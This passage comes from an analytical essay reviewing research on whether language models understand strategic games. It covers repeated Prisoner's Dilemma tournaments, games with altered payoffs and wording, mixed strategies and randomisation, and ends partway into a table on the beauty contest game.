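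Mitchell also describes a 2007 experiment in which babies preferred a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill to one that had pushed it down. In 2012, another team noticed that the helped puppet bounced when it reached the top. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the pushing, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed. A replication by 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

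New payoffs are easy to generate. A two-player game with two moves each has eight payoffs, so whole numbers from 0 to 99 give 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, possible tables, more than there are tokens in the largest training sets. But new numbers don't always make a new problem. If the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are changed to 94, 61, 17 and 8 but keep the same order, defecting is still best, so the tester has to change the order of the payoffs as well as their size.

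New wording matters because familiar text can affect a model even when the task stays the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them. In a game, the tester can make two complementary changes. One is to replace "cooperate" and "defect" with invented words, which removes a cue that might have helped the model. The other is to keep the familiar words and change the payoffs so that those words suggest the wrong move.

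To separate beliefs from choices, the tester can ask a player for the probability that the opponent will cooperate and then for a move. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is best when that probability is above one half. A player who says 0.8 and defects has failed to act on its forecast, while one who says 0.2 and defects has responded correctly, even if the opponent then cooperates. Both get the same payoff against the same move by the opponent, so the score alone would not distinguish them. Asking for the forecast first could prompt a player to use it, so some players should choose a move without being asked for a forecast.

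An opponent that copies the player's moves for ten rounds and then always defects will expose a player with a fixed habit of cooperating. It won't expose a player that copies its opponent's last move, since that player adapts after one round, or one that just counts recent moves. To distinguish these players from one that reasons about incentives, the tester can announce a change in the opponent's payoffs and look at the player's next move, before there is any new behaviour to copy or count.

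If predictions are fixed in advance, a critic can't call a task a real test of understanding and then dismiss it as pattern-matching once a model passes, and a defender can't decide afterwards that only the successes reflect competence. The predictions should cover the kinds of errors as well as the score. Yetman notes that someone who always reads a map the wrong way round will get lost but is still using the map. Likewise, a player that gets all ten altered games wrong is probably not guessing, since guessing would produce that result only about once in a thousand tries. It may have compared the payoffs correctly but preferred the smaller ones.

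When a test compares models with people, both need the same instructions, examples and practice. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study of nested sentences in which people seemed to beat language models, but the people had received training and feedback and the models had not. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. A model that matches human scores shouldn't also have to use human methods, because a model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general procedure can still add.

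### Which kinds of understanding a game can test

Tests like these are best at measuring inferential understanding, which is mostly the ability to draw the right conclusions about payoffs and opponents. A player that correctly adjusts its choices, forecasts and explanations across many new games is drawing those conclusions. Success in one game is not enough to show this, and success in two-move games may not extend to bargaining or war.

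The evidence for a world model is less direct, because a player's moves don't show how it organises what it knows about the payoffs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the strongest evidence comes from changing a system's internal states and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. Good play gives researchers a reason to look for an internal model of the opponent, but only if the game is well designed.

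Correct play is even weaker evidence that a model's symbols refer to anything. Searle and his critics could watch the same moves and still disagree about whether the model's letter D refers to defecting.

Correct play can't prove felt understanding either, but for a different reason. Suppose one player feels betrayed when an opponent defects, and another, like Goldstein and Stanovsky's chatbot Z, feels nothing but makes the same choices and says the same things. Every result is then equally probable from either player, so no number of games could provide evidence of which one feels betrayed. Asking the players how they feel doesn't help, because a model trained on human writing could describe betrayal convincingly whether or not it felt betrayed.

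Some of Searle's critics replied that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle dismissed this reply, but his remarks about animals suggest a better answer to it. We credit a dog with mental states partly because they make sense of its behaviour, and partly because it has eyes, a nose and skin and is made of much the same stuff as we are. With a language model, behaviour is the only evidence we have, and playing more games only adds evidence of that kind.

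## Evidence from repeated games and tournaments

A player who may meet the same opponent again has to weigh what defecting gains them now against what it may lose them later. The best move therefore depends on how likely another round is, and game theory gives the exact probability at which the best move changes. Researchers can vary the chance of another round and see whether a language model changes its play at that threshold.

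### When cooperation pays

Suppose the opponent is Grim Trigger, a program that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. After each round, the match continues with probability δ. With the standard payoffs, a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round. One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Their expected totals are:

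always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

always defect: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round.

| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
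| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

A player who understands the incentives should therefore switch to defection only when the chance of ending is 75%. This changes slightly with other opponents. Against Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating to score 5 and 0 in turn. Steady cooperation beats this only if δ is at least two thirds, and at a 25% chance of ending it wins by only 12 points to 11.4. Defecting is best for any δ against an opponent that moves at random, so even a perfect player would sometimes defect in the longer matches.

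When δ meets the threshold, cooperation can benefit a player, but players don't have to cooperate, because two players who always defect are in equilibrium whatever δ is.

The same comparison applies to other relationships. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), a seller earns 3 from each honest sale. Passing off poor goods earns 4 once, but the buyer never returns. Honesty earns at least as much overall if the chance of another sale is at least a quarter.

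If both players know which round is the last, however, both defect in it, because nobody can punish them afterward. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't secure cooperation in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it predicts defection in every round.

Backward induction applies only if the players know when the match will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes models that cooperated about 90% of the time in matches of up to 15 rounds. Nobody had told the models about the limit, and cooperation can be an equilibrium for players who think the match may well go on, so their cooperation was not necessarily a departure from equilibrium.

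### Seven tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros started six of their seven tournaments with 24 players, two copies each of ten fixed programs and two language models. The programs included Grim Trigger, several versions of Tit for Tat, and Bayesian, which estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best response. Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every player played every other, for a total of 276 matches per phase. Between phases, high-scoring types gained copies and low-scoring types lost them.

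The older pair of models was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer pair was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a Random player back into the population in every phase. In the last tournament, the newer pair and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku faced only Bayesian and Random players and one another. The models made 31,949 decisions in all. The table gives the percentage of moves in which each model cooperated.

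| Tournament | Chance of ending | Gemini | OpenAI's model | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 63 | 81 | |
| Older models | 25% | 47 | 80 | |
| Newer models | 10% | 85 | 88 | |
| Newer models | 25% | 77 | 87 | |
| Newer models | 75% | 2 | 96 | |
| Newer models, Random put back | 10% | 84 | 87 | |
| Three language models | 10% | 93 | 96 | 96 |

At 75%, Gemini defected, as the benchmark requires, while GPT-4o mini cooperated. Both had instructions to maximise their total score, so GPT-4o mini's cooperation was a mistake. No copies of GPT-4o mini remained by the third phase, and the tournament ended with 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of Suspicious Tit for Tat, a program that opens by defecting.

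The two models' average scores were almost the same, at 2.21 points per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when there were still many cooperators. Gemini went on to play mostly against other defectors, which earned each player 1 point per move.

Language models always survived in the other six tournaments, and Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude from this that they are highly competitive. But survival was easy because the number of copies depended on the square of a type's score relative to the average, rounded to a whole number. A type with two copies had to score roughly 13% below average to lose one. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, no type gained or lost a copy in five phases, and even Random survived. In the first six tournaments, the models ranked between fourth and ninth in score per move.

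Gemini did not always follow the benchmark either. When a match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, a player facing Grim Trigger should never defect, but Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 70% of its moves against that strategy. It averaged 21.9 points over 20 matches, while a player who always cooperated could expect about 29.

### The case against "stochastic parrots"

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the language models they tested reason rather than just recall training text. They point out that random endings, unpredictable opponents and rival language models create situations that no text can have covered. They also find that the models have distinct styles, or "strategic fingerprints", although all of them have presumably read the same literature. Finally, they say that the models adapt to the ending probability and to their opponents and explain how they do so.

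A player that had memorized whole matches would fail in new situations, but a rule such as Tit for Tat gives a move after any history because it needs only four entries, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Random endings don't make such a rule harder to use. If the chance of ending is constant, the expected number of remaining rounds is the same in round 2 as in round 12, so a player never has to count rounds.

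The distinct styles are weak evidence because models that only recited advice could have them too. One company's post-training might favour advice to be nice, and another's might favour advice to punish defectors. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran the models at different temperature settings, with GPT-4o mini at 0.7 and Gemini at Google's default.

Adaptation is better evidence, because a rule based only on the last round could not have produced Gemini's drop from 85% to 2%. The stated ending probability must have affected its moves. However, the prompt supplied that probability, and textbooks explain that cooperation needs a long enough future. The game was also easy to recognise from its standard payoffs and the letters C and D, and Gemini recommended Tit for Tat by name in one of its explanations. Other researchers disguise the game, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma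 with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, labels the moves blue and yellow.

Gemini may therefore have applied a rule such as "defect if the game will probably end soon". Applying that rule takes more than repeating a phrase, because the model has to recognise that 75% is high, but it doesn't require comparing the payoffs. Testing ending probabilities of 45% and 55% would help to show whether Gemini used such a rule or compared the payoffs, because the best reply to Grim Trigger changes between those two values. Payne and Alloui-Cros tested only one probability above the threshold, and they ran that tournament once.

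That tournament is also poor evidence that Gemini models its opponents, because a player can defect at 75% without thinking about them. Two language models classified a sample of the written explanations and agreed that 103 of 147 from Gemini in this tournament contained no model of the opponent. This classification doesn't show whether such explanations cause the moves.

Payne and Alloui-Cros see adaptation to opponents in the last tournament, where Gemini's cooperation rate rose to 93%. They suggest that Gemini recognised it was no longer playing simple programs. But its responses to particular outcomes changed much less. It cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, the same as in the earlier 10% tournament, and 9% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, up from 3%. Nearly the same responses will produce more cooperation if the other players defect less often.

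### Correct forecasts and poor coordination

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested five models, including GPT-4, on many two-player games. Each match had ten rounds, and the players were told this. The options had neutral labels such as J and F. A model's score was the points it earned divided by the points it would have earned if both players had chosen what was best for it in every round.

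GPT-4 scored 87% in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 80% in a family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. In that game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7; otherwise neither gets any. Akata and colleagues conclude that models do well when self-interest is enough and badly when they have to coordinate. The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because two players who took turns perfectly in the Battle of the Sexes would average 8.5 points, or 85%.

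The individual matches are more informative. In Akata and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10. GPT-4 scored 80 against a program that always cooperates and 45 against one that always defects. Against a program that defects once and then always cooperates, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection and scored 90. Grim Trigger would have scored the same in all three matches.

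Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving, but it raised GPT-4's score because the third program kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. Still, a good score in this game is not much of an achievement. GPT-4 scored 581 points in total against all eight opponents, itself included, while the program that always defects scored 640.

A single sentence in the prompt about the other player changed GPT-4's play in two cases, so it was not simply following Grim Trigger, which responds only to past moves. When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which is the best response. When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began cooperating again in round 3, according to a 2023 preprint of the same study.

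GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes with a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do. It kept choosing the option worth more points to itself, so the two players matched in only half the rounds. It scored 50 points, but would have scored 85 by following the pattern throughout. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when the prompt presented it as an observer of the match.

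GPT-4 could therefore predict its partner's moves but didn't use the predictions. When Akata and colleagues had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began alternating in round 5. According to the preprint, GPT-4 had originally answered with a single token, so the first result may understate what it could work out. But the new prompt also helped by making GPT-4 consider its partner's next move, which a player who understood the game well would have done unprompted.

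The improvement carried over to games with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play both games, some against ordinary GPT-4 and some against GPT-4 with the extra prediction step. Participants who faced the version with the prediction step coordinated more often and scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes, and they were more likely to think they were playing a human. Their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma hardly differed from the other group's.

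### Comparisons with people

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 about the payoffs, earlier moves and current scores to check that they had not misread the prompt. The models answered most of the questions correctly at least 80% of the time. Llama 2 did much worse with an earlier version of the prompt, in which it had to add up the points itself.

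The amount of game history in the prompt also affected how Llama 2 played. Against an opponent that always defected, it began defecting within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but with the whole history it drifted back towards cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. Anyone who saw only the full-history results might have concluded that Llama 2 couldn't recognise a hostile opponent.

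Fontana and colleagues then had the models play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. All three models cooperated more when the opponent did, which Fontana and colleagues count as a minimum of strategic behaviour. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were also more cooperative than people usually are. But these opponents never retaliate, so defecting would have earned more in every round. A player can't know this at the start, but could learn it well within 100 rounds.

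In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) took two published experiments on people and repeated them with six language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, the models played rock-paper-scissors against two programs that followed exploitable habits 80% of the time after a win or a loss.

The first program repeats its move after a win and switches to the move that beats the one it just played after a loss. The second program repeats its move after a loss and switches to the move that its last move beats after a win. Over 50 rounds against the first program, the language models averaged 4.5 more wins than losses, and people averaged 2 more. Against the second, people averaged 6.4 more wins than losses, while the models averaged 6.4 more losses than wins.

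A habit of the models explains much of this reversal. After losing with scissors to a program's rock, for example, most of the models tend to switch to paper. This beats the first program, which stays with rock, but loses to the second, which switches to scissors. The models kept this habit against both programs, while people adjusted their play to the opponent. A researcher who had used only the first program could have concluded that language models read their opponents better than people do.

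Writing out steps before answering did not solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 did worst against the second program, with about 20 more losses than wins.

The other experiment varied the chance of another round in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10. Cooperating with a Grim Trigger player has a higher expected payoff than defecting only if that chance is above (100 − 65) / (100 − 35), or about 0.54, so it does at 75% but not at 50%. The human data come from a 2005 study.

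| What the players knew about the length | People's cooperation | Models' cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| 50% chance of another round | 27% | 38% |
| 75% chance of another round | 38% | 38% |
| Exactly one round | 10% | 16% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10% | 21% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 24% |

People cooperated more once the probability passed the threshold, but the models on average did not. Whatever the probability, Claude 3.5 almost always cooperated and DeepSeek-R1 almost never did. DeepSeek-R1's play is defensible for a player who expects others to defect.

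Claude 3.5's play is harder to defend. It cooperated every time when the prompt gave the chance of another round as zero, but only 37.5% of the time when the prompt specified exactly one round, although both prompts describe the same game. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning a possible future encourages models to cooperate, as one would expect if they react to the wording rather than the incentives.

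Newer models show the same insensitivity. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that includes GPT-5.2, found that models' cooperation with a repeated partner did not depend on the chance of another round. In games where players instead had information about their partners' past behaviour, models even cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Gemini's sharp response in the 75% tournament therefore seems to be an exception, although Payne and Alloui-Cros also used a more extreme probability than Zheng and colleagues did in their repeated matches.

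### Newer models and the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and about 827,000 decisions. In the ten games that measure cooperation, most matches lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Random pairs of letters replaced the names of the moves.

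Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also changed a great deal between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while at Google it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to each company's training. That is plausible, but it is hard to predict a model's cooperation rate just from knowing that OpenAI or Google made it, because their models cover most of the range.

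These results also make the fingerprints look less stable. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament and 50% of the time in Affonso's games. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 85% and 29%. The games, opponents and prompts all differed, so a model's style evidently depends on the set-up as well as its training.

Each of the 25 models matched its partner's choices in 62% to 85% of rounds, averaged over six coordination games. A player wins one of these games by avoiding a match, so the apparent progress since GPT-4 is hard to interpret. We can't tell from the averages whether newer models have learned to take turns.

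The last round gives clearer evidence. Akata and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, and suggested that training on next-token prediction made it focus on the immediate context. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, 54% of ninth rounds and no tenth rounds. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% in the ninth round to 1.5% in the tenth. Since these models were also trained on next-token prediction, this training doesn't prevent a model from treating the last round differently.

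Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed programs. Against Tit for Tat, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which scores 32 points over ten rounds with the standard payoffs. Defecting in every round, the solution given by backward induction, scores only 14. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern therefore suits this opponent better than constant defection does. GPT-5 Nano, which defected almost constantly, would score far less. Gemini 3 Pro may have learned from its training text to defect at the end, but if so, it applied that lesson to a game whose moves had no familiar names.

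Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in the ninth round and 57% in the tenth and final round. People usually cooperate in only 10% to 20% of final rounds. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so most of its play, including in the final round, fits a strategy of copying the opponent's previous move.

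Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for this model, because its explanations mention fairness even in the last round, but allows that the model may not be applying backward induction. The prompt described the rules and the history but did not tell the model to maximise its points, so cooperating at the end was not necessarily a mistake. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by asking the model which move would earn it the most points in round ten, then playing the game again with an instruction to earn as many as possible.

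## Evidence from games with altered payoffs, wording or rules

Zheng and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could change Claude 3.5's move even though the game stayed the same. One-shot games, in which the players meet only once, allow cleaner tests because the model has no earlier moves to copy.

Researchers can test whether a model's choices depend on a game's payoffs or its wording by changing the payoffs and keeping the familiar wording, or by keeping the payoffs and changing the story.

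Two small changes to the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, made separately or together, produce three other well-known games.

| Change to the standard payoffs | Game | Best reply to C | Best reply to D | Who gets the largest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prisoner's Dilemma | D | D | A lone defector |
| 5 lowered to 2 | Stag Hunt | C | D | Two cooperators |
| 0 and 1 swapped | Snowdrift | D | C | A lone defector |
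| Both changes | Prisoner's Delight | C | C | Two cooperators |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Prisoner's Delight, one move is best whatever the other player does, but in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift the best move depends on the other player's choice, so a player has to predict it.

### Stories and payoffs

Researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, which were current in 2023, on all four games. They presented each game in five settings, including a chat between friends, a business meeting and a negotiation between countries. Each model played every combination of game and setting 300 times and gave only its move.

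GPT-3.5's choices depended mostly on the story that framed the game. Within a given setting, its play hardly changed from one game to another. It usually defected, even in the Prisoner's Delight, where defecting always earns the player fewer points than cooperating. When the researchers prompted it to explain one such choice, it generated the false explanation that defecting earned more points whatever the other player did.

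GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs, but it played Snowdrift much like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the Stag Hunt much like the Prisoner's Delight. A very simple rule, choosing the move that could lead to the largest payoff in the table, would produce the same two pairs. A player using this rule responds to its own incentives but not the other player's, and doesn't need to consider what the other player will do.

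Llama 2 distinguished the games more finely in most settings, though it sometimes defected in the Prisoner's Delight and cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. All three models cooperated more when the other player was a friend.

In earlier experiments, people also played the same game differently depending on whether its story was about Wall Street or a community. A story can be relevant to the decision. A friend is more likely to cooperate than a stranger, which is a good reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least for a player who cares only about points. Changing the story is therefore a fair test of attention to payoffs only in games where the best move doesn't depend on what the player expects the other to do.

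### Payoff tables from a random generator

The solutions to all four of these games are in textbooks. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* by filling payoff tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9. Their games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. They mainly tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, by asking it for the probability with which each player should choose each option.

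Nie and colleagues scored the answers by exploitability. They added up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, then divided by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs in the table. A Nash equilibrium scores 0, and they counted anything below 0.10 as a success. Matching pennies shows how strict this threshold is. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins 1 point from the other if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. If both choose heads 60% of the time instead, the player who wants a match could gain 0.16 points by always choosing heads, and the other could gain 0.24 by always choosing tails. The answer fails because its exploitability is 0.4 ÷ 4, or exactly 0.10.

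The table gives the percentage of games in which at least one of four answers succeeded. The "cautious rule" is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

| Options per player | Untrained | With three solved examples | Cautious rule | Trained on solutions | Trained on a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 10 | 72 | 100 | 85 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 74 | 97 | 66 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 28 | 61 | 37 |
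| 7 | 0 | not tested | 10 | 32 | 18 |

Nie and colleagues say that the untrained model is perfectly accurate on textbook games, though their tables cover only generated games. They conclude that it recalls the answers to famous games and cannot compute new ones. Solved examples should help a model that has a method for solving games, but they cut this model's success on the smallest games from 34% to 10%, which supports their conclusion. They suggest that the model tried to match the new game to a template.

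The comparison with textbook games is not quite fair, however. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a correct answer can be a single letter, while many of the generated games require a pair of mixed strategies in a strict computer format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, followed the required format in only 8% of its answers and scored close to zero, so its score is weak evidence about its grasp of games. The models also had to answer without writing out any steps, and few people could solve a game with five options per player that way, though Nie and colleagues didn't test any. Still, the cautious rule is easy to apply and did twice as well as the untrained model on the smallest games, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's score.

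The training results give more support to the view that prediction can produce a general method. In one version, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on randomly generated games, each paired with the equilibrium that a solver had computed. This is ordinary next-token training, but each step uses a new payoff table, so memorised solutions are of little use. The training games had only two or three options per player, yet success on games with five options rose from 2% to 61%. When only the first answer counts, success rose from 0% to 33%.

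In the other version, the model never saw a solution and received a higher reward for less exploitable answers. This worked less reliably. Three training runs reached 58%, 40% and 14% on games with five options.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the trained models based their answers on the payoffs. Reordering the rows and columns or rescaling the payoffs, neither of which changes the game, hardly affected answer quality. They then expanded games with three options to twelve by adding options that no sensible player would choose. The models trained on solutions still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 1% on ordinary games of that size. The added rows contained only payoffs lower than any in the original game, so a model could have identified them by their low numbers without reasoning about the opponent. Even so, the trained models handled payoff tables much better than the untrained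 model did, and they learned to do so by predicting text.

### A prize that shouldn't matter

In 2001 the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published a version of matching pennies that separates a player's own incentives from the opponent's. Row wants the two choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. V is either 80 or 320, and each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
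|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | V and 40 | 40 and 80 |
| Row plays Bottom | 40 and 80 | 80 and 40 |

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities have to leave the other player indifferent between the two options. Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Then Column expects

Left: 40p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 40p

Right: 80p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 40p

These are equal when p is one half, and V doesn't appear in either. Now let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects

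Top: Vq + 40(1 − q)

Bottom: 40q + 80(1 − q)

These are equal when q = 40/V, so raising V from 80 to 320 leaves Row's mix at one half and lowers Column's probability of Left from 1/2 to 1/8. Row shouldn't try for the larger prize any more often, because Column now plays Left less often.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models scaled versions of this game and had them write out their reasoning before choosing. The options were labelled with neutral letters, and Foster varied the letters and their order in twelve ways. Each decision was made in a new conversation, and the payoffs were hypothetical. The table gives the results, in percentages, for games in which Row's special prize was $200, $400 or $800 and the other payoffs were $100 and $200.

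| | Row plays Top, $800 | Column plays Left, $200 | Column plays Left, $400 | Column plays Left, $800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 52 | 19 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98 | 48 | 38 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | over 99 | 50 | 19 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | over 99 | 51 | 2 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97 | 50 | 48 | 47 |

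As Row, every model went for the large prize by playing Top, as did 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects when the prize was 320. Choosing Top can be sensible here, although it also looks like the rule that would explain GPT-4's grouping of the four games. With the $800 prize, Top pays more on average than Bottom if Column plays Left more than one time in eight. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, which played Left 19% of the time, Top pays an average of $233 and Bottom $181.

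As Column, five of the six models played Left less often when Row's prize rose, although Column's payoffs stayed the same. They were responding to the opponent's incentives, which a rule based on one's own largest payoff can't explain. The theory requires a further response when the prize goes from $400 to $800, but most of them did not make one.

Gemini played the two roles inconsistently. As Column, it took into account Row's incentive to go for the prize and always played Right. As Row, it went for the prize as if Column would not anticipate this. If Gemini played against itself, Row would usually get $100 when Bottom would have paid $200.

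Some of the 50% figures in the table are misleading. With the $200 prize, Gemma as Row chose whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, across all the stakes Foster tried. Since each option came first half the time, its choices matched the equilibrium mix exactly. Nemotron's results as Column have the same cause. If the order had not varied, these models would have seemed to choose one option nearly every time.

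Changing the numbers and letters did not fully disguise the game either. When Gemini played Row, it mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies with the $400 prize and 27% with the $800 prize. Recognising the game did not lead it to play the equilibrium.

Foster read 68 replies in full. In all those from Gemma, Qwen and Claude Haiku, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then gave a reason for choosing a single option. In one, Gemma noted that a player in equilibrium would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. This is defensible in a game played only once, because if Column really plays Left one time in eight, Row's options are worth the same. Choosing a single option becomes a weakness when an opponent can study many decisions by the same model, as any competitor of a company that uses the model could.

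### Choosing at random

To play a mixed strategy, a player has to find the right probabilities and then choose moves with those probabilities. In a task with no opponent, Foster tested the second ability alone by telling the models to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise.

The models could hardly choose letters with the probabilities they were given. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the more likely letter, so they never chose J when told to choose it one time in three. GPT-6 Luna chose the more likely letter in all but 6 of 960 replies. Writing out reasoning increased the errors. Qwen's average error across nine target probabilities was 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first.

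This is surprising for systems whose output depends on random draws. To follow the instruction, a model that answers with one token need only give J a probability of one third, because its answer is drawn at random according to its probabilities. But these networks put nearly all the probability on one letter, so the draw almost always produces that letter.

Models that could see their last few choices tended to even them out. When the target was one half, all 48 of Gemma's sequences of ten decisions contained exactly five of each letter. A fair coin gives exactly five heads in ten tosses only about a quarter of the time. Five of the six models switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent could have predicted most of their choices.

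Foster then gave the models an optional tool for generating a random number between 0 and 1. With it, all six came within about 3 percentage points of the stated probabilities on average, roughly as close as chance allows. They could interpret the instruction but had lacked a way to carry it out. In matching pennies, the tool helped only the models that used it. Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna usually did, and an opponent could gain no measurable advantage by studying their play. Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions with the larger prizes. An informed opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Gemma and the other three models.

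The same failure appears in rock-paper-scissors, a game everyone knows. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had GPT-4o mini play single rounds, answering with one letter. Across seven versions of the prompt, it chose rock 77% of the time on average, paper 12% and scissors 11%. A player who always chose paper against this average mix would win 77% of rounds and lose 11%. When the prompt told the model to choose randomly, rock rose to 90%, and adding that random play is the best strategy lowered it only to 87%.

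A model that strongly prefers rock may still understand why randomness is useful. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated this understanding from the preference by giving models the option, in every round, of having their move chosen at random. In the game, which is based on an old Chinese story about a horse race, each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and uses each once. The faster horse wins the round. If one player picks at random from the horses that remain, no order of play gives the other an advantage, so random play by both is an equilibrium.

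When told in the prompt that random play was the equilibrium, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash often accepted the random move against one another. Two weaker models kept to fixed plans whatever they were told. The stronger models could therefore act on the advice, but this doesn't show that they could have worked out the equilibrium themselves. Against the weaker models, they rightly stopped playing randomly and exploited the fixed plans, which earns more than equilibrium play.

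People are not naturally good at randomising either. Foster notes that people's choices in laboratory games are often close to the equilibrium as a group, while individuals depart from it. Tennis players and penalty takers, who have practice and a lot at stake, do better. In Yang's small trial, a human player kept losing with clever plans, then broke even after starting to use prime numbers to randomise. The models' failure to randomise is therefore a practical weakness that a simple tool can fix, and weak evidence about whether they understand opponents.

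### Thinking about what others think

Economists use a game called the beauty contest to measure how far people reason about one another. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects others to choose at random, with an average of 50, should pick about 33. Someone who expects others to pick 33 should pick about 22, someone who expects 22 should pick about 15, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. Each step of this reasoning is one level.

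Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three standard models with three reasoning models by asking them to play this game and several variations, 100 times each. They took the human results from earlier experiments. The table gives their estimates of the average number of steps. In the Guessing Game, the two players have different multipliers and choose from different ranges of numbers.

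| | Two thirds of the average | Half the average | Four thirds of the average | Two thirds, only two players | Guessing Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
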